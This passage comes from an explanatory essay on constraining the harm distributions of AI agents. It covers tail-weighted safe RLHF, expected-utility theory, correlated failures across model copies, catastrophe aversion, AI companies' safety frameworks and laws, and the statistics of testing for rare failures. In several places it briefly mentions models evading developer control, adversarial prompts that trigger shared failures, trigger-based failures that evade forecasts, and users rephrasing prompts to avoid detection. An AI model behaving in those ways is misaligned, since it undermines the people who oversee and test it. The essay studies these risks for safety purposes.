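| 0.9-quantile | 88 ± 10% | −3.0 ± 10.9 | 39.6 ± 10.6% | 31.8 ± 9.7% |
| Worst tenth (CVaR) | 97 ± 0% | 56.6 ± 10.4 | 28.6 ± 7.8% | 24.9 ± 6.6% |
| Linear | 94 ± 3% | −0.5 ± 11.6 | 34.2 ± 2.8% | 28.9 ± 13.4% |
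| Power | 96 ± 1% | 9.5 ± 8.7 | 30.4 ± 2.0% | 20.7 ± 2.7% |
| Exponential | 96 ± 1% | 22.2 ± 10.0 | 28.0 ± 6.1% | 19.9 ± 2.2% |
| Wang | 96 ± 0% | 27.9 ± 15.0 | 24.7 ± 1.7% | 25.5 ± 8.1% |

The last four sets of weights rise gradually towards the worst responses. The risk reductions are scaled differently from row to row, so only their signs and their sizes relative to the spread are informative.

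According to the paper, RAD models consistently give a higher proportion of safe responses than the baselines, but two of the seven versions fell below Safe RLHF on average. The versions with 0.9-quantile and linear weights did not reduce even the risk they targeted. On HarmBench, the equal-weight and Wang versions lost slightly more comparisons than they won. The CVaR version won slightly more than it lost, but the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. Only the power and exponential versions clearly led, and about half of their comparisons were ties.

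The CVaR version had the highest share of safe responses and greatly reduced the cost of the worst tenth, although its mean cost was higher than Safe RLHF's. This fits the earlier evidence of safety compensation under an average limit. The CVaR, quantile and linear versions were less helpful than Safe RLHF, as measured by reward model scores, while the other four were about as helpful.

The two methods also used different training algorithms. Safe RLHF trained an additional network to estimate future rewards and costs, and RAD did not, so some of the differences may not come from the constraints. The equal-weight version is a partial check, since it used RAD's algorithm without giving the tail any extra weight. It did no better than Safe RLHF, which suggests that the other versions' gains came from the tail weights. This evidence is weak because there were only three runs, with a spread of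 five percentage points.

Even the successful versions give very rare responses limited extra weight. The largest weight is 3 in the power version, about 3.2 in the exponential version and 10 in the CVaR version. A response that occurs once in a million prompts would therefore contribute at most ten times as much to the targeted risk as it does to the mean. It would also be unlikely to appear in a training batch.

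## When the average is the right thing to limit

In expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, people compare options by an average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if minimising the mean of some disutility function. If cost measures disutility correctly, its mean captures everything that matters about a policy's risk. A defender of expected-cost limits can say that policy C passes because dollars of damage are the wrong scale, and that the designer should change the scale and keep the average.

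### A convex cost scale

Suppose the designer raises the damage on each trip to a power k before averaging. With k above 1, the scale is convex, so each extra dollar counts for more than the one before. The policies then have these mean costs:

| Power k | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.01 |
| 1.1 | 12.6 | 20 | 50 | 1.01 |
| 1.5 | 31.6 | 316 | 31,623 | 1.04 |
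| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 1.12 |

For every k above 1, a budget equal to A's score accepts A and D and rejects B and C. The convex scale does better here than dominance over A, which rejects D. It also lets the designer keep the standard training methods, as long as the scale applies to the total damage of an episode and not to each step. Evans and Verlander wanted regulators to judge accidents in this way.

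The theory does not fully support a budget, however. Someone who minds harm always gives it some weight, but the multiplier λ falls to zero when the agent is under budget. A fixed weight on disutility would follow the theory more closely.

The harder problem is choosing k. If the budget is set at A's score, it allows a fire that costs 10,000,000 to have a probability of up to one in 4 million when k is 1.1, one in a billion when k is 1.5 and one in a trillion when k is 2. The consistency conditions do not determine k, because, as *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) points out, a person can satisfy them with any degree of aversion to risk or fondness for it. The conditions do not even require someone to prefer a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51 per cent chance of saving ten.

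People disagree about the scale. The Dutch line for fatal accidents corresponds to a power of 2. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) describes a survey on road accidents in which respondents' choices implied a power of 0.84. Applied to dollars, that power would make C the best of the three policies with a mean of 10.

Second-order dominance avoids the choice of k because it uses only the rankings on which all convex scales agree. People who favor a power below 1 would still object, and those who accept the rankings must also agree on a benchmark.

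A steep scale can also make an average limit unworkable. If k is 2, a disaster that costs a trillion dollars uses up A's budget of 100 at a probability of one in ten billion trillion. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, yet it would decide whether the policy passes. Tarsney raises the same difficulty for expected value in general, since a tiny chance of an astronomical outcome can outweigh everything else.

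### Independent runs

A company that pays for all the damage its robots do may care only about the yearly total. If the robots make a million independent trips under policy B, they will break about 10,000 windows, with a standard deviation of about 100, so the total damage will be 10,000,000, give or take about 1 per cent. Policy A would cost exactly 10,000,000, so the company has little reason to prefer it.

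This argument is sound for broken windows but weaker for fires. The spread of the total, as a share of its mean, is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of accidents. A million trips under policy C cause one fire on average, but there is a 37 per cent chance of no fire and a 26 per cent chance of two or more, so the total is hard to predict. The spread would fall to 1 per cent of the mean only after ten billion trips, during which the robots would burn down about 10,000 buildings.

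Tarsney reports that philosophers generally agree that long-run arguments for maximising expected value fail. The strategy is mathematically guaranteed to succeed only over an infinite series of independent choices, and everyone makes a finite number. A large company can reply that a million trips are enough for most purposes, but the people whose buildings burn down don't face a long series.

Some losses also end the series of trips. If a company with assets of 5 million follows policy C, the first fire bankrupts it. Its chance of completing a million trips is 37 per cent, and of completing ten million, about one in 22,000. The mean of 10 per trip describes a large group of such companies, but no single company can make up for a fire on later trips. If a disaster destroyed a whole society, there would be no later trips and no group of similar societies to average over.

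### Copies that fail together

The calculation for broken windows also assumes that the robots fail independently. If a million copies of one model all meet the same unfamiliar situation, they may each break a window at the same time. Suppose this happens with probability 0.01 and otherwise no copy does any damage. Each copy still follows policy B and the expected total is still 10,000,000, but the company now faces a one in 100 chance of losing a billion. Under policy C, copies that always failed together would have a one in a million chance of burning down a million buildings, at a cost of 10 trillion.

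Weak correlation is enough to undo most of the benefit of a large fleet. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula for the variance of an average over N agents:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance for one agent and ρ is the average correlation between pairs of agents. Only the first term shrinks as N grows. For a million trips under policy B, a correlation of 0.0001 raises the spread of the total from 1 per cent of its mean to 10 per cent, and a correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 100 per cent.

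An expected-cost limit cannot detect joint failures, even when it applies to the whole fleet, because the mean is the same whether copies fail together or separately. A designer could still use an average by first applying a convex scale to the fleet's total damage. That would penalise joint failures correctly, but the designer would need to know how often they happen, which tests of one copy at a time do not show.

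Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios to measure correlation between different models. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the remainders. Averaging over more models could not reduce the variance of the remainder below 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model. Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. The experiment measured trading decisions, not harmful failures, so it does not give a value of ρ for accidents.

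In a simulated market, the same team showed that shared information can make agents fail together. When the agents read a mixture of neutral comments, they kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. When every agent instead read eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, and only language models were trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The comments told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the result shows that a shared false input can cause joint errors, but not how often such an input would arise.

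Buying models from several companies may help less than expected. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cautions that the amount of excess agreement depends on what one expects from independent models, since many models get hard questions wrong because the questions are hard. This distinction matters for explaining the agreement but makes little difference to the total damage, because a situation that is hard for every model still causes many accidents at once.

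Copies of a single model are likely to be more alike than models from different companies. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one adversarial prompt or unusual case can trigger the same failure in every agent built on the same model. Averages are therefore a good guide to a fleet's total when accidents are frequent and have separate local causes, such as a loose paving stone, but a poor one when a flaw in the shared model causes the accidents.

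### Background risk

A city where delivery robots operate also suffers floods, crashes and other fires. People who care about the city's total damage should compare totals, and the damage from other sources can change which policy dominates. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, proved a surprising result about such cases. Restated for costs, let X and Y be the costs of two policies with finite means. If E[X] is less than E[Y], there is a random background cost Z, independent of both, such that

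P(X + Z > t) ≤ P(Y + Z > t) for every level t

With this background cost, the policy with the lower mean first-order dominates the other, so everyone who prefers less total damage should choose it. A second theorem applies when the means are equal but one policy has a lower variance. Some independent background cost then makes that policy second-order dominate the other.

The first result holds because adding the background Z makes the gap between the two exceedance curves at any level a weighted average of the original gaps at all levels. If the weights are nearly equal over the range where the curves differ, this average has the same sign as the total area between the original curves, which is the difference in means.

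The background must have the right shape as well as enough spread. It can't have a maximum, because the policy with the worse worst case would then have the higher possible total. A normal distribution has no maximum, but its tails thin out too quickly to work when the policy with the lower mean has the worse worst case. Pomatto and colleagues show that mixing normal noise with a small amount of thicker-tailed noise is enough. For example, a background with a standard deviation of $3,525 makes an equal chance of winning $12 or losing $10 dominate not gambling, and 98.6 per cent of that background is normal noise.

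For the delivery robots, the calculation is simple if the background has a Laplace distribution, which has a central peak and exponential tails. The table shows how large its standard deviation must be for each policy to first-order dominate policy A:

| Policy | Mean cost | Highest cost | Background needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.01 | 11 | 0.20 |
| A fire with probability nine in ten million, otherwise 0 | 9 | 10,000,000 | 68 million |
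| A larger disaster with probability nine in a billion, otherwise 0 | 9 | 1 billion | 6.8 billion |

Twenty cents of background uncertainty is enough to reverse the strict test's rejection of D, which is a good reason not to apply dominance to tiny excesses in isolation. For the fire and the larger disaster, the background must be almost seven times the size of the event itself. Policy C can never dominate A, however large the background, because its mean is exactly 10 and the theorem requires a strictly lower mean.

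Tarsney independently discovered the same effect and examined how far it extends. In one example, an option has a 50 per cent chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two lives. Its expected result is better than doing nothing if p is above 0.25. If the background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution that falls within 500 lives of its centre 95 per cent of the time, the option also dominates doing nothing once p is above about 0.2523. For ordinary gambles like this, a small amount of background uncertainty makes dominance agree almost exactly with the mean.

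Tarsney also proved that the agreement fails for rare extremes. If the background stays fixed while an option's advantage comes to depend on an ever larger outcome with an ever smaller probability, with the means unchanged, the option eventually stops dominating. The same is true of rare disasters in the table, where a background of 68 million is enough for the fire but not for the disaster that costs a billion.

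His sufficient condition for dominance uses the favourable and unfavourable areas from Leshno and Levy's almost-dominance rule. The ratio of the favourable area to the unfavourable area must exceed the largest factor by which the background's probability density changes over the range of possible costs. Designers can therefore derive ε from the other risks people face, instead of choosing it by opinion.

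Whether a regulator faces enough background risk depends on the size of the disaster. A national regulator's uncertainty about all other accident damage probably exceeds 68 million a year, which is enough for a single burnt building. But there is unlikely to be an independent risk several times larger than a disaster on the scale of a whole country. Tarsney argues that people who care about the total value in the world face vast uncertainty about how much value it already contains. Few regulators have such a broad task, and a person whose home burns down has little reason to add that loss to everyone else's.

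The background damage must also be independent of the agent's behaviour. If much of it comes from copies of the same model, it tends to be high when this agent fails, so the theorem does not apply.

### Whether large accidents deserve extra weight

The moral case for limiting the average is strongest when the harm is measured in deaths. If every life counts equally, a thousand deaths in one accident seem no worse than a thousand in separate accidents. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, quotes researchers who argue that officials have a duty to save as many lives as possible, which means minimising expected deaths. Standard cost-benefit analysis also uses expected deaths, multiplying them by a fixed monetary value.

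Giving large accidents extra weight can lead to more deaths on average. Suppose a regulator counts an accident with n deaths as n² and can afford only one of two measures. The first prevents ten separate deaths that would otherwise be certain. The second removes a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, so it prevents one death on average. The first measure scores 10 and the second 1,000, so the regulator chooses the second, and nine more people die on average than if it had chosen the first.

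Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that aversion to catastrophes can also conflict with fairness. Suppose that either one of two people faces certain death, or each faces an independent 50 per cent chance of it. Sharing the risk seems fairer. But it replaces exactly one death with a 25 per cent chance of none, a 50 per cent chance of one and a 25 per cent chance of two, which is a mean-preserving spread. If v(n) is the disutility of n deaths, a preference for sharing requires

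¼v(0) + ½v(1) + ¼v(2) < v(1), or v(2) − v(1) < v(1) − v(0)

The second death must therefore matter less than the first. Someone averse to catastrophes holds the opposite view, so a single disutility function for the number of deaths cannot represent both preferences.

The conflict does not always arise. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) notes that Keeney assumed that people's risks are independent. If a fair lottery chose which of the two people would die, each would face a 50 per cent risk and they would never both die. Linnerooth-Buyer adds that people may reasonably care about how a risk arises and who controls it, which a function of the death toll leaves out. A regulator can also limit individual risks separately from large accidents, as the Dutch rules did.

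Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, goes further and argues that a shared fate can be better than separate ones. For each possible outcome, his method finds the level of well-being that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. It then averages these levels over the outcomes. In the example below, a survivor has a well-being of 1 and a victim 0. An outcome with one survivor and one victim is worth 0.25, less than the average well-being of 0.5, because it is unequal.

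| Hazard to two people | Number of deaths | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery chooses one victim | Always 1 | 0.25 |
| Independent risks of 50 per cent | 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 per cent | 0.375 |
| A shared risk of 50 per cent | 0 or 2, equally likely | 0.5 |

All three hazards cause one death on average, so a limit on expected deaths treats them equally. Someone averse to catastrophes prefers the lottery, while Fleurbaey prefers the shared risk. He reasons that when everyone will be equally well off whatever happens, the population is like one person taking a risk, and its members' expected well-being should decide. The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar point about a family of four who must fly when one of four aircraft is defective. Rheinberger and Treich quote his advice that the family should take the same plane, because each member has the same chance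 of survival either way but nobody is likely to be left bereaved.

Surveys also give little support to catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of choices about other people's lives. People accepted larger and rarer accidents in 13 results and avoided them in three, and the other three were mixed. One study asked 222 people about the London Underground. In that study, 20 per cent thought that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were worse.

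Survey answers can depend heavily on the question. Hammerton and colleagues (1982) asked 118 people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and a separate 1 in 100 risk of death for each member, and 100 chose the certain death. In a later study by other researchers, 42 of 53 people chose the separate risks. Most of the surveys also used scenarios with fewer than 1,000 deaths, and people may struggle to grasp larger numbers. The surveys are therefore weak evidence about how to treat disasters that affect a whole society.

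There are better reasons for extra weight at that scale. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Rheinberger and Treich also discuss, compares 200 certain deaths, a 50 per cent chance of 400 deaths and a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths. Each has 200 expected deaths, just as policies A, B and C have the same mean cost. Sunstein would give priority to preventing the third, because losing 200 million people, two thirds of the population of the United States, would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200. Survivors of such a disaster might not have the hospitals, food supplies and working government that survivors of a train crash still have.

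Fleurbaey defends shared risks, but he suggests that people often want to avoid catastrophes because they fear one generation's disaster will endanger later ones. His method already accommodates this concern because it counts everyone affected, including future people. If a disaster would prevent recovery or end humanity's future, the immediate death toll understates the harm, even if every life has equal weight. An expected-cost limit can reflect this only if its designer includes those later losses in the cost.

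## Writing a limit that can be checked

Aviation and nuclear regulators set a maximum frequency for disasters and ask for evidence that they will happen less often. AI companies and lawmakers have mostly limited what a model can do, which is easier to measure. A limit on the distribution of harm would be more direct, but it is hard to check because most tests will miss rare disasters.

### What AI safety rules limit now

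In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts these limits with the capability thresholds that AI companies use. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company adds safeguards or halts a release. One example is the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

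Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds mainly show that harm is possible. The probability of harm also depends on outside conditions, such as who wants to misuse the model. But capability thresholds have a practical advantage, because testers can measure an ability before anyone is harmed, whereas they have no records for estimating how often a disaster that has never happened will occur.

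Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. None of the companies stated a tolerance that combined probability with severity. OpenAI, for example, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic losses ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Google DeepMind's policy explicitly set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Misalignment is the risk most like policy C, where the agent's own behaviour causes the disaster.

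The median score was 18 per cent. The scores depend on a standard that one of the paper's authors helped propose, and they measure what companies wrote rather than what they do. The finding that stated probabilities were absent is simpler and depends less on the scoring.

California and the European Union have since built on these policies in law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The bill's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a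 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The law gives no probability at which a risk becomes "material". Large developers must publish a safety policy and comply with it, but they define its thresholds themselves. The words "single incident" also leave out harm that builds up gradually. Two thousand incidents that each cause $1 million in damage would cause $2 billion in total, but none would count as a catastrophe. Lines that limit the frequency of fatal accidents have the same gap.

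The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to a stated risk. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules apply from August 2025 and are enforced from August 2026. Under Future of Life Institute's text of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers must estimate the probability and severity of each serious risk. They must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

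These estimates can be purely verbal, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". For the four listed risks, the decision to release a model depends on measurable tiers of capability, and developers may add risk estimates. They must also leave a safety margin for errors, including tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves but must do so in advance, so they cannot raise it just before a release. A developer could therefore comply without limiting either the average harm or its tail.

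### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that a company does state a limit, such as one fire per million trips, and that its robot completes n test trips without a fire. If each trip independently has a probability p of a fire, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were any higher, more than 95 per cent of such tests would have included a fire.

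| Test trips, all clean | 95% upper bound on p | Chance that B has a clean record | Chance that C has a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | almost 0 | 37% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | almost 0 | 5% |

A test of a thousand trips will almost certainly include some of policy B's broken windows but none of policy C's fires. One fire during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. Demonstrating the aviation limit this way would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying continuously for more than 340 years.

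A limit on the mean can be hard to check, even though a sample mean can be calculated without observing a rare event. Under policy C, the true mean is 10, but 1,000 trips nearly always give a sample mean of 0. If one of those trips caused a fire, the sample mean would jump to 10,000. A sample of 1,000 trips therefore can't give an estimate close to the true mean.

No test can put an upper bound on the mean unless costs have a known maximum. After 1,000 clean trips, a disaster with a probability of one in a million remains possible, and if its cost could be anything, so could the mean. If no trip can cost more than M, then n trips without any damage give

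E[C] ≤ 3M/n

with 95 per cent confidence. For a maximum of 10,000,000, a thousand clean trips show only that the mean is at most 30,000. Bringing the bound down to 10 takes three million trips, the same number that it takes to show that fires happen no more than once in a million trips. A tester who wants to confirm the mean therefore needs just as much evidence about the tail.

When some trips cause damage, the tester can use Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any quantity with a known range. With 95 per cent confidence, the true mean is at most the sample mean plus M√(3/(2n)). A Safety-Gymnasium robot can have up to 1,000 unsafe steps in an episode, so with 100 test episodes the bound is 122 steps above the sample mean, while the budget is 25. Methods that use the spread of the sample can give tighter bounds, but they depend on the sample containing some of the worst cases.

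Tail averages are even less certain because they use only part of the sample. Tetteh and Fleming estimated the average cost of the worst tenth from the ten worst of 100 episodes. For policy B, whose true tail average is 100, this estimate would be 0 in 37 per cent of tests, 100 in another 37 per cent and 200 or more in the rest. B would therefore pass a limit of 25 more than a third of the time. Tetteh and Fleming also ran each policy with its randomness switched off, so that it always took its average action. Such a test can miss failures that random choices cause, so it is informative only if the deployed agent also runs that way.

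### A guarantee about the mean

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* makes a statistical check part of training. Its method, HC-RLHF, divides the prompts into two sets. It trains the model on the first set under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean cost. The trained model then responds to the m prompts in the second set, and the method calculates an upper bound on its mean cost:

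U = sample mean + t × s/√m

Here s is the standard deviation of the sample, and t depends on the required confidence. t is about 1.64 for a large sample and 95 per cent confidence. If U is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the previous model.

The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the method has at most a chosen probability δ of returning a model whose expected cost exceeds the limit. Safe RLHF has no such guarantee. But the guarantee covers only expected cost, so if the limit were 11, returning a model with policy B's cost distribution would count as a success.

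In an experiment with δ set to 10 per cent, the researchers repeated the procedure 30 times, and it never returned a model that broke the limit. With zero failures in 30 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5 per cent, just enough to support the promised 10 per cent. The support is somewhat weaker than it looks because the trials reused data from the same set and so were not fully independent.

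The proof also assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution. This is usually a good approximation for large samples, but rare disasters can make it badly wrong. Suppose a robot burns down a building on one trip in 100,000, so its mean cost is 100, and the budget is 10. A test of 4,000 trips, the size of the safety test in one of the paper's experiments, would include no fire 96 per cent of the time. The sample mean, the standard deviation and U would then all be zero, and the robot would pass a check with a nominal confidence of 95 per cent even though its mean cost is ten times the budget.

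The paper mentions Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative when costs are bounded. In this example it would add a margin of about 194,000, so the robot would fail, but so would a robot that never damaged anything. Learned cost scores for language models usually span a much narrower range than dollars of damage, which makes the normal approximation more reasonable. With such a narrow range, though, the scores may not reflect how much worse a disaster is than an ordinary bad answer.

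The guarantee also depends on the prompts staying the same after deployment. The paper acknowledges that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common, or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection. Because the paper measures harm with the learned cost model, an error in that model carries over to the guarantee.

Vignola and colleagues base their guarantee on a model of the robot instead of a long test. The guarantee requires bounded costs and enough prior knowledge to identify at least one policy that is safe under every plausible version of the robot's dynamics. It doesn't require millions of clean runs, but it too covers only expected cost, and it is only as reliable as the assumptions about the dynamics.

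### Estimating failures that tests miss

With a language model, unlike a robot, a tester can calculate the probability of a particular harmful response without waiting for it to appear, because the model assigns a probability to every token.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study each query's elicitation probability, the probability that it produces an unwanted behaviour. This probability may be negligible for most queries, so the danger comes from the few for which it is highest. The researchers found that the highest probability in a set of queries rises predictably as the set grows. They used this pattern to forecast behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

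This is the best reason to think that developers can learn about rare failures without observing them. A test with a million queries could support a forecast for a billion. But the forecast assumes that later queries resemble the test queries and that the pattern continues. A failure with its own trigger, such as a particular date or phrase, may not follow the pattern. The method also forecasts only whether a behaviour will occur, so a developer would need to estimate the harm separately.

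Another approach is to produce the rare failures deliberately. *PosteriorBench* (2026) evaluates methods that take a language model and an unwanted behaviour and generate realistic examples of that model behaving that way. With a suitable method, a tester could also estimate the behaviour's frequency by importance sampling. If an altered model gives a certain harmful response a thousand times as often as the original, the tester counts each occurrence as a thousandth. This underestimates the risk if the altered model misses some of the ways the behaviour can occur, so it is useful that the benchmark also measures how well the examples cover the possibilities.

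No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples from the original model until it has real examples of the behaviour and then trains a copy on them. This baseline still needs the brute-force search that the training is meant to replace. If the behaviour has a probability of one in a million, finding the first example takes a million responses on average.

Comparing a system with a benchmark has the same limitations. After n runs, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true exceedance curve is nowhere more than √(3/(2n)) above the sample curve. For 1,000 runs, this margin is 3.9 percentage points, several times the frequency of policy B's broken windows. At any single cost level that no run exceeded, the 3/n rule gives a tighter upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the probability of exceeding it, which is still far too high to exclude policy C.

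In most cases, the result then depends on the test's starting assumption. Some tests start from the assumption that the new model dominates the benchmark and reject it only if there is enough evidence against it, so a small test will usually pass a policy like C. A safety test should start from the opposite assumption and require evidence that the model dominates. No finite sample can provide that evidence at a cost that the benchmark never exceeds, because the tester would have to show that the model's probability of exceeding that cost is exactly zero.

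A test can find a difference between models without showing that one dominates another. *SHARP* (2026) compared the risk scores of 11 language models on the same 901 prompts and found a clear overall difference, but could not separate many of the closely ranked models. Its Friedman test ranks the models on each prompt and compares their average ranks. The worst model on a prompt gets the same rank whether its answer is slightly or catastrophically worse than the others, so a good average rank is not evidence of dominance.

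### Benchmarks for successive releases

Many AI companies already judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that these baselines include human performance, the company's previous model and competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies that let each company take its competitors' practices into account. Anthropic reasoned in its policy that if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

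That can be true of a single decision, because withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available. As a general rule, it permits a risk of disaster whenever the model used for comparison carries the same risk, so two companies with equally dangerous models can each cite the other's as justification. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which every comparison looks acceptable while the total risk rises.

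California's definition partly guards against this. It excludes the risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if that information comes from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained general-purpose AI model). A developer cannot claim this exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same dangerous instructions.

Exact dominance prevents drift between one company's releases. If the second model is no more likely than the first to exceed any cost, and the third is no more likely than the second, then

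P(C₃ > t) ≤ P(C₂ > t) ≤ P(C₁ > t) for every level t

so the third model also dominates the first. Second-order dominance carries over in the same way. A tolerance at each release breaks the chain. Suppose that the first robot breaks a window on 0.1 per cent of trips, and that each later release may add 0.1 percentage points. After nine releases, the robot breaks windows as often as policy B, and every release has passed. A proportional tolerance compounds, so an extra 10 per cent each time increases the risk more than tenfold over 25 releases.

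The EU code includes a comparison of this kind. A developer can skip some requirements, such as giving outside evaluators access after release, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer can disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. A reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published or have gone through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. Requiring the assessment limits drift, but an older model can qualify without it if there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

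Even a rule with no tolerance allows some in practice, because tests have a margin of error. If each release only has to come within 3.9 percentage points of the previous one, small increases can go unnoticed each time and add up. Comparing every release with the same fixed benchmark prevents this accumulation. However, a fixed benchmark for each run does not limit the total number of accidents as use grows.

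### A candidate specification

One way to address these problems is to combine several limits. The following version is for a fleet of delivery robots that will make a million trips in total:

| What it limits | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A named catastrophe | At most a 1% chance of any building fire during the whole deployment |
| Mean cost of a trip | At most 10 |
| Expected excess over 100 | At most 1 |
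| Confidence | 95% that all three limits hold |

Damage is never negative, so the limit on its mean is also a limit on its expected excess over 0. If costs can be negative, as in Safe RLHF, the designer should limit the expected excess over 0 instead of the mean, so that very harmless responses cannot offset harmful ones.

| Policy | Mean | Expected excess over 100 | Chance of a fire in a million trips | Result |
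|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| B | 10 | 9 | 0 | Fail |
| C | 10 | 9.9999 | 63% | Fail |
| D | 1.01 | 0 | 0 | Pass |

The two excess limits accept A and D and reject B and C. Neither a limit on the mean nor a requirement to dominate A does this. The two limits also bound the excess at other levels. The excess curve is convex, so the expected excess over 50 is at most 5.5, and the curve never rises, so the expected excess over any level above 100 is at most 1. Training can use the standard Lagrangian method with one multiplier for each limit, as long as the agent can observe how much damage it has already done on a trip.

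The excess limits alone would still permit a fire on one trip in ten million, or a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one fire during the deployment. The catastrophe limit excludes this. It applies to the whole deployment because copies of a model may fail together, and a per-trip limit would not show how many fires to expect at once. A designer who does not know how strongly failures are correlated can require a fire probability of at most one in 100 million per trip. This is enough however the failures are correlated, because the chance of at least one fire cannot exceed the expected number of fires.

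Showing by counting that the probability is that low would take 300 million trips without a fire, 300 times as many as the fleet will ever make. The ratio would be the same for a fleet of any size, because a larger fleet needs a proportionally lower probability per trip. Simulated trips could make up the shortfall, but only if the simulator accurately reproduces the causes of fires.

A physical limit on damage makes testing much easier. If the maximum damage is 10,000,000 dollars, confirming the excess limit takes 30 million trips without damage above 100 dollars. If the robot's design prevents it from doing more than 1,000 dollars of damage, 2,700 such trips are enough. These figures give 95 per cent confidence in each limit separately. For 95 per cent confidence in all three together, the tester can split the permitted error equally among them, which raises the 3 in the formulas to about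 4.1.

Engineers can also break a disaster into stages. Ziosi and colleagues describe how the nuclear industry uses event trees, which map what may follow from an initial fault. Suppose a fire can start only if the robot hits a gas heater, the heater then leaks and the gas ignites. If the probabilities of these stages are at most 1 in 1,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the probability of a fire is at most 1 in 100 million. Testing each stage separately takes 3,000, 3,000 and 300 clean trials, a total of 6,300 instead of 300 million. The smaller total is enough only if the tree is complete, since a fire that starts in the robot's battery would bypass all three stages.

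### Objections to the candidate

A list of named catastrophes omits the ones that nobody has thought of. The excess limits count damage from any cause, so in principle they cover unforeseen disasters, but tests are unlikely to reveal those disasters. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies had committed to a process for identifying new kinds of risk.

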